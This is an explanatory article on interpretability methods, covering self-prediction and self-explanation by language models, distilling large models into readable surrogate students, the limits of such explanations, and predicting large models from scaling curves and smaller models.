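GPT-4o was the more capable model, yet it predicted Llama's answers much less accurately than Llama predicted its own. Testing each model on the other rules out the explanation that one was simply better at the task. More training would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

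Another control used the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself. Fine-tuning it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its behaviour, and this second round of training included no questions about what it would answer. The model's predictions still matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour only 21.7%, so it had not just memorized facts about its old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally simulates its own answer and then reads off the property. Asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", it might compute "Fuji" and then report "u". This would explain why models failed on longer answers, such as naming the main character of a story they would write. The advantage in self-prediction was also only 0.8 percentage points for GPT-3.5, and it disappeared when the task was to predict whether hints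 or follow-up questions would sway the model. On that task, Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises an objection to this kind of evidence. Models trained differently may differ in which behaviour they predict well, so a model could predict its own answers best without any introspection. The objection matters less for choosing an explainer, since an outside model does worse either way. A bigger limitation is that predicting an answer doesn't explain it. A model that correctly reports "u" hasn't shown why it would write "Fuji", and anyone could get the same information by running it on the sentence.

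### Describing one's own activations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, extended the comparison to a model's internals. They trained explainers to describe autoencoder features from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They inserted each feature's direction straight into the explainer's input, where the numbers for a word would normally go, rather than giving the explainer texts that activate the feature. When the explainer was Qwen or the 70-billion-parameter Llama, they added a learned projection to translate the direction into the explainer's format.

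The first score in the table is GPT-4.1 mini's rating of how closely the descriptions of new features matched existing ones. The second is the simulation score when the explainer had to describe a whole activation instead of a single feature. Both scores are out of 100. The last column shows how similarly the explainer and the subject respond to the same texts.

| Explainer | Match with existing descriptions | Simulation score, whole activations | Similarity to subject |
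|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the subject itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 | same model |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 77.1 | 46.9 | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, projection fitted in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, projection starting from random numbers | 63.9 | 12.6 | not given |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 0% |
| Copying the description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | |
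| Llama 3.1 8B without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 | |

Li and colleagues conclude that a model has "privileged access" to its own internals, but the table shows that two close relatives of the subject model described its features just as well as the subject did. The advantage seems to extend to other models whose activations are in the same format.

The results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama support the same conclusion. It has almost nine times as many parameters as the subject but didn't produce better descriptions. Fitting the projection in advance to translate the subject's activations into the larger model's nearly tripled the score on whole activations, so much of the difficulty was in processing the input. Without a good translation, it and Qwen scored lower on whole activations than a method that copied the description of the most similar known feature.

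The measure compares activations number by number, without first mapping one model's activations onto the other's, so the similarity of zero for Qwen doesn't mean that it represents text in a completely different way. An explainer that reads example texts, like GPT-4 in the OpenAI study, avoids this problem.

Li and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama to describe the features of a slightly larger model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Llama's descriptions scored 34.5, barely more than the 33.1 from copying the description of the nearest known feature in the same layer. Gemma scored 43.5 on its own features, and its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 on them. Llama probably scored low more because it belongs to a different model family than because it is slightly smaller. The instruction-tuned version beat the original Gemma by almost 14 points, so skill at writing descriptions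 can matter more than being the same model.

The reference descriptions are unreliable. The researchers examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero. They attributed over 40% of these scores to poor reference descriptions and only about 27% to ordinary mistakes by the explainer.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Li and colleagues also trained models to predict the effects of two experiments on the subject model. The first replaced activations in the subject with activations from a different sentence, as in activation patching. The second removed a hint, such as "The answer is B", from a multiple-choice question. The explainer had to predict whether the subject's answer would change and, if so, what the new answer would be. The table shows how often it got both right.

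| Subject | Experiment | Subject predicts itself | Other model predicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Replacing activations | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Replacing activations | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | Removing the hint | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Removing the hint | 63.8% | 56.7% |

Without the training, the models scored only 3% to 9% when predicting themselves. Each model again predicted itself better than the other model did, but this doesn't show that a model can inspect its own activations. When trained without the replacement activation as input, Qwen still scored 59.9% on itself and Llama 45.2%. Both scores are higher than the other model achieved with the activation. Most of the advantage must therefore come from something else, such as the subject's ability to work out its own answer from the text. The hint test allows a similar shortcut, since a model can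 predict what it would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question.

A model may also be unable to state the rules it follows itself. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to sort short strings of words by simple rules, such as whether they contain "lizard". It learned ten rules well enough to classify more than 90% of strings correctly, including strings altered to mislead it. When asked to state the rules, it failed in all 200 attempts. After further training on correct explanations, its accuracy at stating the rules was still 0% for seven of the ten.

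The same study tested models without fine-tuning, using each one's three best rules. A 13-billion-parameter model stated the rule correctly 1% of the time, GPT-3 7% and GPT-4 72%. An explainer evidently needs some minimum ability, but whether a model reaches it depends on training as well as size. Sherburn and colleagues think GPT-4's training in following instructions may account for part of its lead. The newer 8-billion-parameter Llama models learned to write usable descriptions of features.

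### Must the explainer be the stronger model?

After OpenAI published its study, some readers argued that an explainer has to be at least as capable as the model it explains. A more capable model probably uses more sophisticated algorithms, and a weaker one might follow each step without seeing how the steps fit together, just as a beginner can understand every move in a grandmaster's chess game and still miss the plan.

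Others replied that the explainer never has to understand the whole model at once. It only has to be able to describe one piece at a time, and a larger model has more pieces, not necessarily harder ones. Suppose every neuron in a network performs one simple operation on two neurons in the layer below. Tracing a neuron in the 32nd layer back to the input could involve more than four billion paths. But an explainer that already has good descriptions of the 31st layer only has to describe one simple operation.

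The evidence so far doesn't settle the dispute, because every explainer in these studies was stronger than its subject or close to it in size. It does show that a stronger model can still explain a weaker one poorly. GPT-4 failed to describe most of GPT-2's neurons, GPT-4o predicted Llama less accurately than Llama predicted itself, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama described a smaller Llama no better than the smaller model described itself. So if a small explainer fails on a large subject, its lack of ability may not be the only reason, or even the main one.

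The reply also has a weak point, because it assumes that the pieces are simple. A neuron that responds to legal citations, Portuguese verbs and the number seven needs three descriptions. *NeuronScope* (2026) presents a method for such neurons that breaks a rough first explanation into components, groups them into distinct meanings, and revises each description by checking it against the neuron's activations. Each step is a smaller job than describing the whole neuron, which should suit a weaker explainer.

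OpenAI's procedure also didn't follow the layer-by-layer plan. GPT-4 described each neuron in terms of the original text, without using descriptions of the neurons below it, which is the hard way to describe a deep neuron. But scores don't always fall with depth. In Transluce's study of Llama, the average score fell from the first layer to the eleventh and then rose. A proper test of the reply would build each layer's descriptions on those of the layer below, and small errors could then add up. If each layer's descriptions preserved 95% of what mattered and the losses multiplied, only 19% would be left after 32 layers.

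In *Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?*, EleutherAI researchers tested whether written descriptions can replace even one part of a model. They approximated one block of neurons with a wider network in which few neurons are active at a time. A language model described each neuron, and a simulator predicted the neurons' activations from those descriptions. Replacing the real activations with the simulated ones harmed the model's predictions about as much as setting the block's output to zero. A similar experiment with autoencoder features gave similar results.

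False activations could explain much of the damage. Suppose the block has 10,000 neurons, of which 50 are active on a given token. If the simulator wrongly activates just 1% of the others, it adds about 100 false activations to the 50 real ones. Each description could look accurate in isolation even though most of the block's simulated activations were false. EleutherAI's researchers conclude that the descriptions need to be more detailed. Dividing a model into pieces makes each description easier to write, but each one must be far more accurate for the descriptions to explain the model together.

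Anyone can use a small model to propose descriptions of GPT-4's features from the texts in OpenAI's public viewer. A researcher could hold back some of the texts to test the descriptions. But texts chosen because they activate a feature are a poor test of whether its description is too broad, and outsiders can't check whether other texts activate the feature.

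## Training a small copy of the large model and studying the copy

Someone who has only a large model's answers can train a small model to reproduce them and then study the small model. This is called distillation, and the small model is called the student. Companies mostly use distillation to get a cheaper model. If the student is meant to explain the large model, it should also be something a person can read or take apart, such as a formula with 20 terms.

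A stand-in like GPT-2 was not trained on GPT-4's answers, so it resembles GPT-4 only as far as similar training made the two alike. A student is trained to match its target, which usually gives it better prediction fidelity but makes the match weaker evidence about how the target works. The training alone is enough to explain why a student agrees with its target, whereas two separately trained models may agree because they solve the task in the same way.

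### How a student learns to copy

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect or invent a large set of inputs.
2. Run the target on each input and record its answer, or the probabilities it gives to possible answers.
3. Adjust the student's parameters to bring its answers as close as possible to the target's.
4. Examine the student, and compare it with the target on inputs that were not part of its training.

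If the target's probabilities are available, the usual loss for an input x is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

loss(x) = Σ P_target(t | x) × log [P_target(t | x) / P_student(t | x)]

The sum covers every possible answer t, and training minimises its average over all inputs. Suppose the target gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, while the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The loss is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. The loss falls to zero when the probabilities match. If the target returns only text, the loss is minus the log-probability the student gives that text. If the target returns a number, the loss can be the squared difference between the two models' numbers.

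Full probabilities carry more information than a single answer but take up far more space. *Thoughts on knowledge distillation*, a forum post, estimates that storing them for 270 million output tokens would take 63 tebibytes, compared with about 1.5 gibibytes for the text of the whole dataset. Users of closed models rarely have this choice because most APIs limit the probabilities they return.

### A formula for GPT-4's medical estimates

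Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, used a linear regression, one of the simplest possible students. They invented 20,000 patients by independently drawing values for 20 risk factors, such as age, blood pressure and smoking. They then asked GPT-4 (the snapshot gpt-4-0613), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten times each for every patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and fitted a separate regression to each model's answers.

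GPT-4's formula starts at −65.2 and adds 0.78 percentage points for each year of age, 14.6 for diabetes, 6.2 for being male, 5.4 for smoking, and so on. The three formulas explained 68% to 88% of the variation in the models' answers.

In another experiment, the models estimated how well a patient's kidneys filter blood from the patient's age, sex, race and level of creatinine, a waste product. An equation from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. Medical consensus has since rejected the adjustment, which can hide kidney disease and delay treatment. Han and colleagues gave their students the same form as that equation:

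| Multiplier | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2009 equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patient | 1.153 | 1.227 | 1.008 | 1.159 |
| Female patient | 1.187 | 1.054 | 1.056 | 1.018 |

GPT-4's estimates were about 15% higher for Black patients than for otherwise identical White patients. Because the researchers drew race independently of everything else, this difference is a good estimate of the average effect of changing only the word for race in the prompt.

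The second row suggests that GPT-4 does not apply the 2009 equation, even though the multiplier of 1.153 is close to the equation's 1.159. GPT-4 raises its estimate for women by about 19%, while the equation raises it by about 2%. The student shows how much a word changes GPT-4's answer, but not how GPT-4 arrives at it.

The formula for heart disease also fails for some patients. For a healthy 40-year-old woman who doesn't smoke and has a blood pressure of 120/80 and ordinary blood tests, the published coefficients give an impossible risk of about −12%. GPT-4's answers presumably level off near zero, which a linear formula can't do.

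The coefficients also depend on what the prompt includes. Being male added 6.2 points when the prompt included all the risk factors, but 13.5 when it included only a basic set. The factors were drawn independently, so dropping some from the formula but not from the prompt would hardly change the coefficient for sex. GPT-4 therefore probably relied more on sex when the prompt gave less information about the patient.

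Han and colleagues tested the student for GPT-4 on 357,113 people in the UK Biobank, a long-running health study. It ranked them by risk slightly better than two standard medical tools did. But the test compared the student's predictions with who became ill, not with GPT-4's predictions for the same people. A student could therefore do well on the test by predicting illness better than GPT-4, even if it copied GPT-4 poorly.

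The researchers also count their students' smooth estimates as an advantage over the language models' answers, which cluster around particular values. Smooth estimates may help a doctor, but for someone trying to explain GPT-4, the clustering is part of its behaviour that the student fails to copy.

### A student that scores sentences

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) trained a student that scores responses instead of producing them. It gives each pair of a prompt and a response a number, called the energy, which should be low if the target would give that response to that prompt. Training adjusts about 71 million of the student's 181 million parameters. The targets were GPT-4o mini, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, each with its own student.

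Training compares a real pair (x, y) with mismatched pairs (x′, y′):

loss = −log [h(x, y) / (h(x, y) + Σ h(x′, y′))], where h = e^(−energy/τ)

The constant τ controls how much small differences in energy matter. With τ = 1, a real pair with an energy of 1 and two mismatched pairs with energies of 3 and 4 give a loss of 0.17. If all three energies were equal, the loss would be 1.10.

What the student learns depends on the mismatched examples it is trained on. One version compared GPT-4o mini's responses only with responses from people or other models. It mainly learned to recognise GPT-4o mini's style, which separated those responses from others but was useless for attribution. In 500 test cases, it had to choose between the prompt sentence behind a piece of text and another sentence on the same topic. It was right 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. A version trained mainly on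 mismatched fragments of prompts and responses, with some of the style comparison, was right 95% of the time.

Rezaee and colleagues then used the student to train another small network, which selects the prompt sentences that influenced a given sentence of the response. The selected sentences should give a low energy when paired with the response sentence, and the rest should give a high energy. Training took 20,000 queries, and each new explanation requires no further queries. Their version of LIME took 1,000 queries per prompt, so the student requires fewer queries overall when a user has more than 20 prompts to explain.

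To test the selections, the researchers prompted the target with only the selected sentences, and then with only the others. They measured how strongly each new text implied the original sentence and subtracted the second score from the first. A larger gap is better. These results come from short biographies that the models wrote from lists of facts:

| Who or what selects the sentences | Gap for Llama | Gap for Gemma |
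|---|---|---|
| The trained network | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME, using only the target's text | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| The target itself, when asked | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Chance | −0.244 | −0.283 |

The trained network came close to LIME on this measure, which Rezaee and colleagues treat as the most reliable, but LIME was far ahead on their two other measures. They also claim that their method beats the targets' own explanations, but on the first measure it does so only for Llama.

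For GPT-4o mini, the main results compare the sentences the network selected with other models' ratings. In 75% of cases, the network's top sentence was among those Gemini 2.5 Flash rated highest. This makes the selections plausible, but it doesn't show that those sentences influenced GPT-4o mini.

### Two students with the same answers

*sparse mlp distillation*, a LessWrong post about copying one block of neurons in a very small model, states an assumption behind much of this work: if two networks have the same input–output behaviour, they are "likely 'doing the same thing'".

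Studying a student model can mislead, because students trained on the same model can learn different rules. In an invented example, a company uses a closed model to decide which emails are urgent, and two researchers each train a student on its decisions. Student A calls an email urgent if it contains the word "today", while Student B does so if it contains a question mark.

| Email | Target | Student A | Student B |
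|---|---|---|---|
| Can you send the invoice today? | Urgent | Urgent | Urgent |
| Could we talk today? | Urgent | Urgent | Urgent |
| Thanks for the report. | Not urgent | Not urgent | Not urgent |
| The printer works again. | Not urgent | Not urgent | Not urgent |
| New: The office closes early today. | Unknown | Urgent | Not urgent |

Both students match the target on every tested email, but they disagree about the new one, so at least one has the wrong rule. Testing more emails of the same kind wouldn't expose the error, because if "today" and a question mark always appear together, both students will still have a perfect score after a million emails.

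### Why several explanations can fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a formal account of this problem. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard statistical analysis found apparent brain responses because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper collects similar results from AI research, in which interpretability methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

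It treats every explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler model that answers questions about the target. Researchers have to choose which questions count and how often each comes up (μ), what kinds of explanation they will accept (ℰ), and how to measure a wrong answer (D). The error of an explanation e is then:

L(e) = average of D(target's answer to q, e's answer to q), over questions q drawn from μ

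In distillation, each question is what the target outputs for a given input, and D can be the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in ℰ has the lowest error. The email task isn't identifiable, because both students have zero error.

Asking more questions can rule out explanations that fit all the earlier answers, but it can never increase the number of explanations that fit. Preferring the simplest explanation sometimes helps too, but students A and B are about equally simple.

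Even testing every possible input may not identify a mechanism. In the paper's example, a tiny network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two parts, P and Q (A and B in the paper). The network outputs 1 if either part is 1. A proposed explanation is a list of the parts that matter, with the others assumed to be stuck at 0.

| | Output for X = 0 | Output for X = 1 | X = 0, P forced to 1 | X = 0, Q forced to 1 |
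|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only P matters | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only Q matters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both matter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three explanations predict the right output for both possible inputs, but only the last stays correct when a researcher forces each internal part to 1. Nobody outside OpenAI can run that test on GPT-4. No set of prompts can distinguish two accounts of GPT-4's internals that predict the same output for every prompt, although new emails can distinguish students A and B.

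### Rudin's objection and a reply

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case against explaining one model with another. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, since a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. If the copy agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user can't tell which cases those are.

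Rudin thinks a more important problem is that a copy can match the original almost perfectly while using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. If its scores follow a curve with age, a linear copy may use race to make up some of the difference.

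Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. For important decisions, she would replace the original with a model that people can read. She points out that three simple rules about age and past crimes predict arrests as accurately as COMPAS does. Her alternative is realistic for heart disease, where doctors already have formulas, but much less so for a model that has to write essays and answer questions on any subject.

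*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that a network has no single correct explanation, but that once researchers have stated their questions, how well a surrogate answers them is a matter of fact. Han and colleagues' student works well for measuring how much, on average, GPT-4's kidney estimate changes if the prompt says "Black" instead of "White". They drew race independently of the other details, which avoids the correlation that Rudin objects to in the COMPAS case. But they can't use the same student to tell whether GPT-4 has memorised an old equation.

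This reply is convincing as long as the result is presented as an answer to the stated question. Rudin's objection applies again if someone presents the student as an account of what GPT-4 "perceives", the word Han and colleagues use for their coefficients. The reply also doesn't help a patient who wants to know why GPT-4 gave her a particular number, because an average over 20,000 invented patients may not describe her case.

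### Inputs that separate the students

The standard check is to hold back some inputs from training and see whether the student still matches the target on them. This detects a student that has memorised its training data. Students A and B would both pass, because the held-back emails are the same kind as the training emails.

To separate them, a researcher can alter an email so that only one clue remains:

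| Altered email | Target | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can you send the invoice? | Not urgent | Not urgent | Urgent |
| The invoice went out today. | Not urgent | Urgent | Not urgent |
| Please send the invoice by five o'clock. | Urgent | Not urgent | Not urgent |

The first email rules out student B and the second rules out student A. A new student that required both "today" and a question mark would pass those two tests but fail the third. The target may be responding to requests that have a deadline, but another rule could still fit all the answers.

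When the large model answers with probabilities or other numbers, researchers can measure the copy's attribution fidelity by comparing how much each change to the input moves the two models' answers. Han and colleagues' formula adds 14.6 points for diabetes at every age. If GPT-4 adds far more at 70 than at 40, a copy that lets the effect of diabetes vary with age will predict GPT-4's answers better. Anyone can check this without querying GPT-4, because the researchers published their simulated patients and the models' answers. Testing the formula on real patients, whose risk factors tend to occur together, would require new answers from GPT-4.

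An efficient way to find useful inputs is to run several students on a large pool of texts and query the target only where they disagree. Running the students takes very little compute, and each answer from the target contradicts at least one of them. The students should differ in form as well as in their random starting points, since students of the same kind may all fail to learn the same rule.

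Researchers can also train students on shuffled answers, pairing each input with another input's answer. If the real student scores better than 20 students trained this way, the probability of that happening by chance is at most 1 in 21, or about 5%. This test guards against a dead salmon result, where a method finds a pattern in noise, but students A and B would both pass it. If several students still fit equally well when the query budget runs out, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one.

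## Predicting the larger model from smaller ones, and where prediction fails

Before a company pays for a very large training run, it can train several small models in the same way and use how they improve with size to predict how well the large one will perform. OpenAI did this for GPT-4. The method can be very accurate, but it mostly predicts averages, which rarely explain why a model gave a particular answer.

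### Extending a curve

The easiest thing to predict is the loss, or minus the average log-probability of the actual next token. As the amount of computation used in training grows, the loss usually falls along a power law:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the training compute. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers train several small models, fit a, b and c to the models' losses, and then insert the large model's compute to predict its loss.

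In this invented example, researchers have trained the first three models and want to predict the last one.

| Training compute | Loss | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | |
| 100 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 (predicted) | 0.50 |
| 100,000,000 | 1.25 (predicted) | 0.25 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by half as much as the one before. The fitted values are a = 4, b = −0.15 and c = 1, and the last model should have a loss of 1.25.

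Extrapolation magnifies small errors. If the third model's loss had been 2.05 by chance, the same calculation would give 1.38 for the last model, so an error of 0.05 would become an error of 0.13. Researchers therefore fit the curve to more than three models if they can, and choose a test with little random variation.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It did this by fitting a curve to the losses of models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results.

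OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, using models trained with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The researchers set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. For each group, they fitted a power law to minus the average logarithm of the pass rate. The published graph shows only the third-easiest group, for which the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI says predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

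The method covers only problems that every model in the series can solve at least once, given enough attempts. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, and researchers can't measure a very low one reliably. The small models therefore provide the least information about problems that only GPT-4 could solve.

OpenAI named one task, Hindsight Neglect, on which a downward trend reversed. The model has to judge whether a bet was a good decision, including cases where a good bet lost or a bad one won. Among smaller models, the larger ones had done worse. Extending that trend would have led to the prediction that GPT-4 would do badly, but it did well.

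OpenAI could not simply have added GPT-2 to its series, because the models in it had to share a training method. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, 2025) studied a related kind of curve, which predicts a model's loss on one dataset from its loss on another. The training data and tokenizer determined these curves, while model size and even large differences in design had little effect. GPT-2 and GPT-4 differ in both data and tokenizer, so a curve fitted to the four GPT-2 models could be wrong for GPT-4 even if it fitted those four perfectly.

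### What a predicted loss leaves out

Different models can have the same loss. Suppose half of a test is code and half is French. One model has a loss of 1.0 on the code and 1.5 on the French, and another has the reverse. Both average 1.25, but a programmer would find them very different.

The curve also doesn't show how a model produces its answers. We can't tell from a loss of 1.25 which words a model relied on or which circuit it used. In a conversation about GPT-4.5 quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5*, a speaker says that test loss is predictable but lower loss brings greater intelligence in "mysterious ways".

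A small model may not help with those questions either. If it can't do a task, it has no working mechanism for researchers to study. This is the case for the smaller Chinchilla models, which can't pick the correct letter in multiple-choice questions. Even a small model that can do the task may use a different mechanism from the larger one, if Venkatesh is right that factual recall in Qwen changes abruptly with size.

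### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

How often small models will lack the relevant mechanism depends partly on whether abilities grow gradually or appear suddenly as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays near chance until models reach a certain size, then rises well above chance. In the GPT-3 family, three-digit addition and subtraction appeared at 13 billion parameters, and four- and five-digit problems only at 175 billion.

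Results on the Word in Context test show how failure in smaller models can mislead. In this test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be at fault. But a larger model with a similar basic design was enough, as Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

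Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps usually come from the way researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only if all L tokens are right, then:

accuracy ≈ p^L

The table applies this to five invented models that answer sums with five digits, where each digit is one token.

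| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 40% | 3.0 | 1% |
| 60% | 2.0 | 8% |
| 80% | 1.0 | 33% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 77% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, but the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A short test exaggerates this jump. The first model would get about one question in 3,000 right, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test of 100.

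The formula assumes that errors on different digits are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false, but its predictions still matched the results. They took GPT-3 models' answers to multiplication and addition problems and counted the edits needed to correct each one. Scored this way, the same answers improved smoothly as the models got larger. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on ordinary accuracy. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, one that gives credit only for an exact match and another that gives credit only if the right option is the most probable.

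Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the probability of the right answer was already improving in small models that still scored near chance. But they pointed out that jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be entirely correct, and that the smooth measure had not let them predict the model size at which a jump would occur.

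### Later evidence on the jumps

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict even when the right answer steadily becomes more probable. The score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, so researchers have to predict those too. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.10 and the most probable wrong answer 0.12, and a larger model gives them 0.20 and 0.25. The right answer has doubled in probability, but the larger model still gets the question wrong.

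Other results suggest that some jumps are real. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), plotted abilities against training loss instead of model size. They found that abilities appear once the loss falls below a threshold, and that switching to a continuous measure doesn't remove it.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. In its experiments, models were trained repeatedly, with only the random seed changed, on tasks that require applying a skill to longer inputs than those seen in training. At a given size, the runs tended to fall into two clusters, one with high scores and one with low scores. Depending on which seed was followed as size increased, performance could rise smoothly or jump suddenly. If 10% of small models and 70% of large ones learn the general solution, the average score rises gradually with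 size even though each model either has the solution or doesn't.

A small model may also fail because it can't use the prompt. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes an argument that many emergent abilities come from a predictable improvement in learning from examples in the prompt, combined with training to follow instructions. If so, a small model could have part of a skill and still fail the usual test for it.

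I find the argument about scoring convincing for arithmetic, because Schaeffer and colleagues changed only the measure and kept the answers the same, but it doesn't show that every ability grows gradually. The practical lesson for studying a small model is to look first for partial success on a continuous measure and to test several training runs, because a single model might fail by bad luck. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends checking whether a jump persists across different measures, prompts and subsets of the data, and whether experiments such as activation patching reveal a mechanism behind it.

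### Multi-step reasoning learned by reinforcement

Multi-step reasoning is a common example in this dispute, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats as unsettled. Wei and colleagues reported that asking a model to write out its steps helped only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) tested questions that require combining several facts from a text. Its results are consistent with an abrupt change, but the paper says its range of model sizes is too narrow to confirm one.

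Those 2022 results came from prompting. Since o1, companies have also used reinforcement learning to train models to reason. A model attempts many problems, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If only a correct final answer earns a reward, training itself uses the all-or-nothing score.

If a problem takes ten steps and all of them must be right, a small model that gets each step right half the time will succeed in about one attempt in 1,000. A larger model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed in about one in nine. In 100 attempts, the larger model would have about 11 successes to learn from, while the small one would probably have none. After training, the gap between them could be much wider. A smoother measure would not make this gap disappear, because the models would now behave differently.

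This is a prediction from the arithmetic, not a result from any of these studies. Researchers can make the threshold less sharp by starting with easier problems, rewarding each correct step, or first training the small model on a stronger model's solutions, though this last method makes it partly a copy of the stronger model.

The size at which an ability appears also changes as training improves. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 that Vitenko studied already checks its own work, so researchers can study that ability in it. GPT-2, with its short context window, would be a much worse choice for studying long reasoning.

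### Whether training data affects small and large models alike

Small models can also help test claims about training. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) asked whether changing the training data affects small and large models in similar ways. On each of ten datasets, including Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and web pages chosen by an algorithm, they trained a model with 57 million parameters and one with 760 million. The larger model took 175 times as much compute to train.

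They then measured every model's loss on six tests. Here, too, an R² of 1 means an exact linear relation.

| Test | R² between small and large models |
|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues) | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 0.97 |
| The Pile (mixed text) | 0.89 |
| SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) | 0.65 |

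A dataset that helped the small model usually helped the large one too. This was true even on HellaSwag, where small models could do no better than guessing. The probabilities behind their answers still responded to the training data much as the large model's did. A small model can therefore help predict how a dataset will affect a larger one even if it can't do the task itself.

The match got worse with an even smaller model, which used 370 times less compute than the large one. Its losses still tracked the large model's on four tests, but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA. The small and large models responded similarly to changes in the data on most individual HellaSwag questions, but differently on many SQuAD questions.

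The datasets in this experiment were very different, which probably makes high correlations easier to get. A model trained on scientific papers will do worse on everyday text than one trained on web pages, whatever its size. Two studies of choices between datasets found less agreement. *DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 training datasets. The better of two datasets for a 150-million-parameter model was also better for a 1-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the eight methods tested for extrapolating from several model sizes gave better decisions than comparing datasets at a single size with the same compute.

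A small model can also predict a larger one poorly because of how it was trained rather than because of its size. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used small models, including newly trained versions of GPT-2 small. With standard learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the parameters, the small models' rankings of datasets had a correlation below 0.75 with the large models' rankings. With much lower learning rates, the correlation rose above 0.92.

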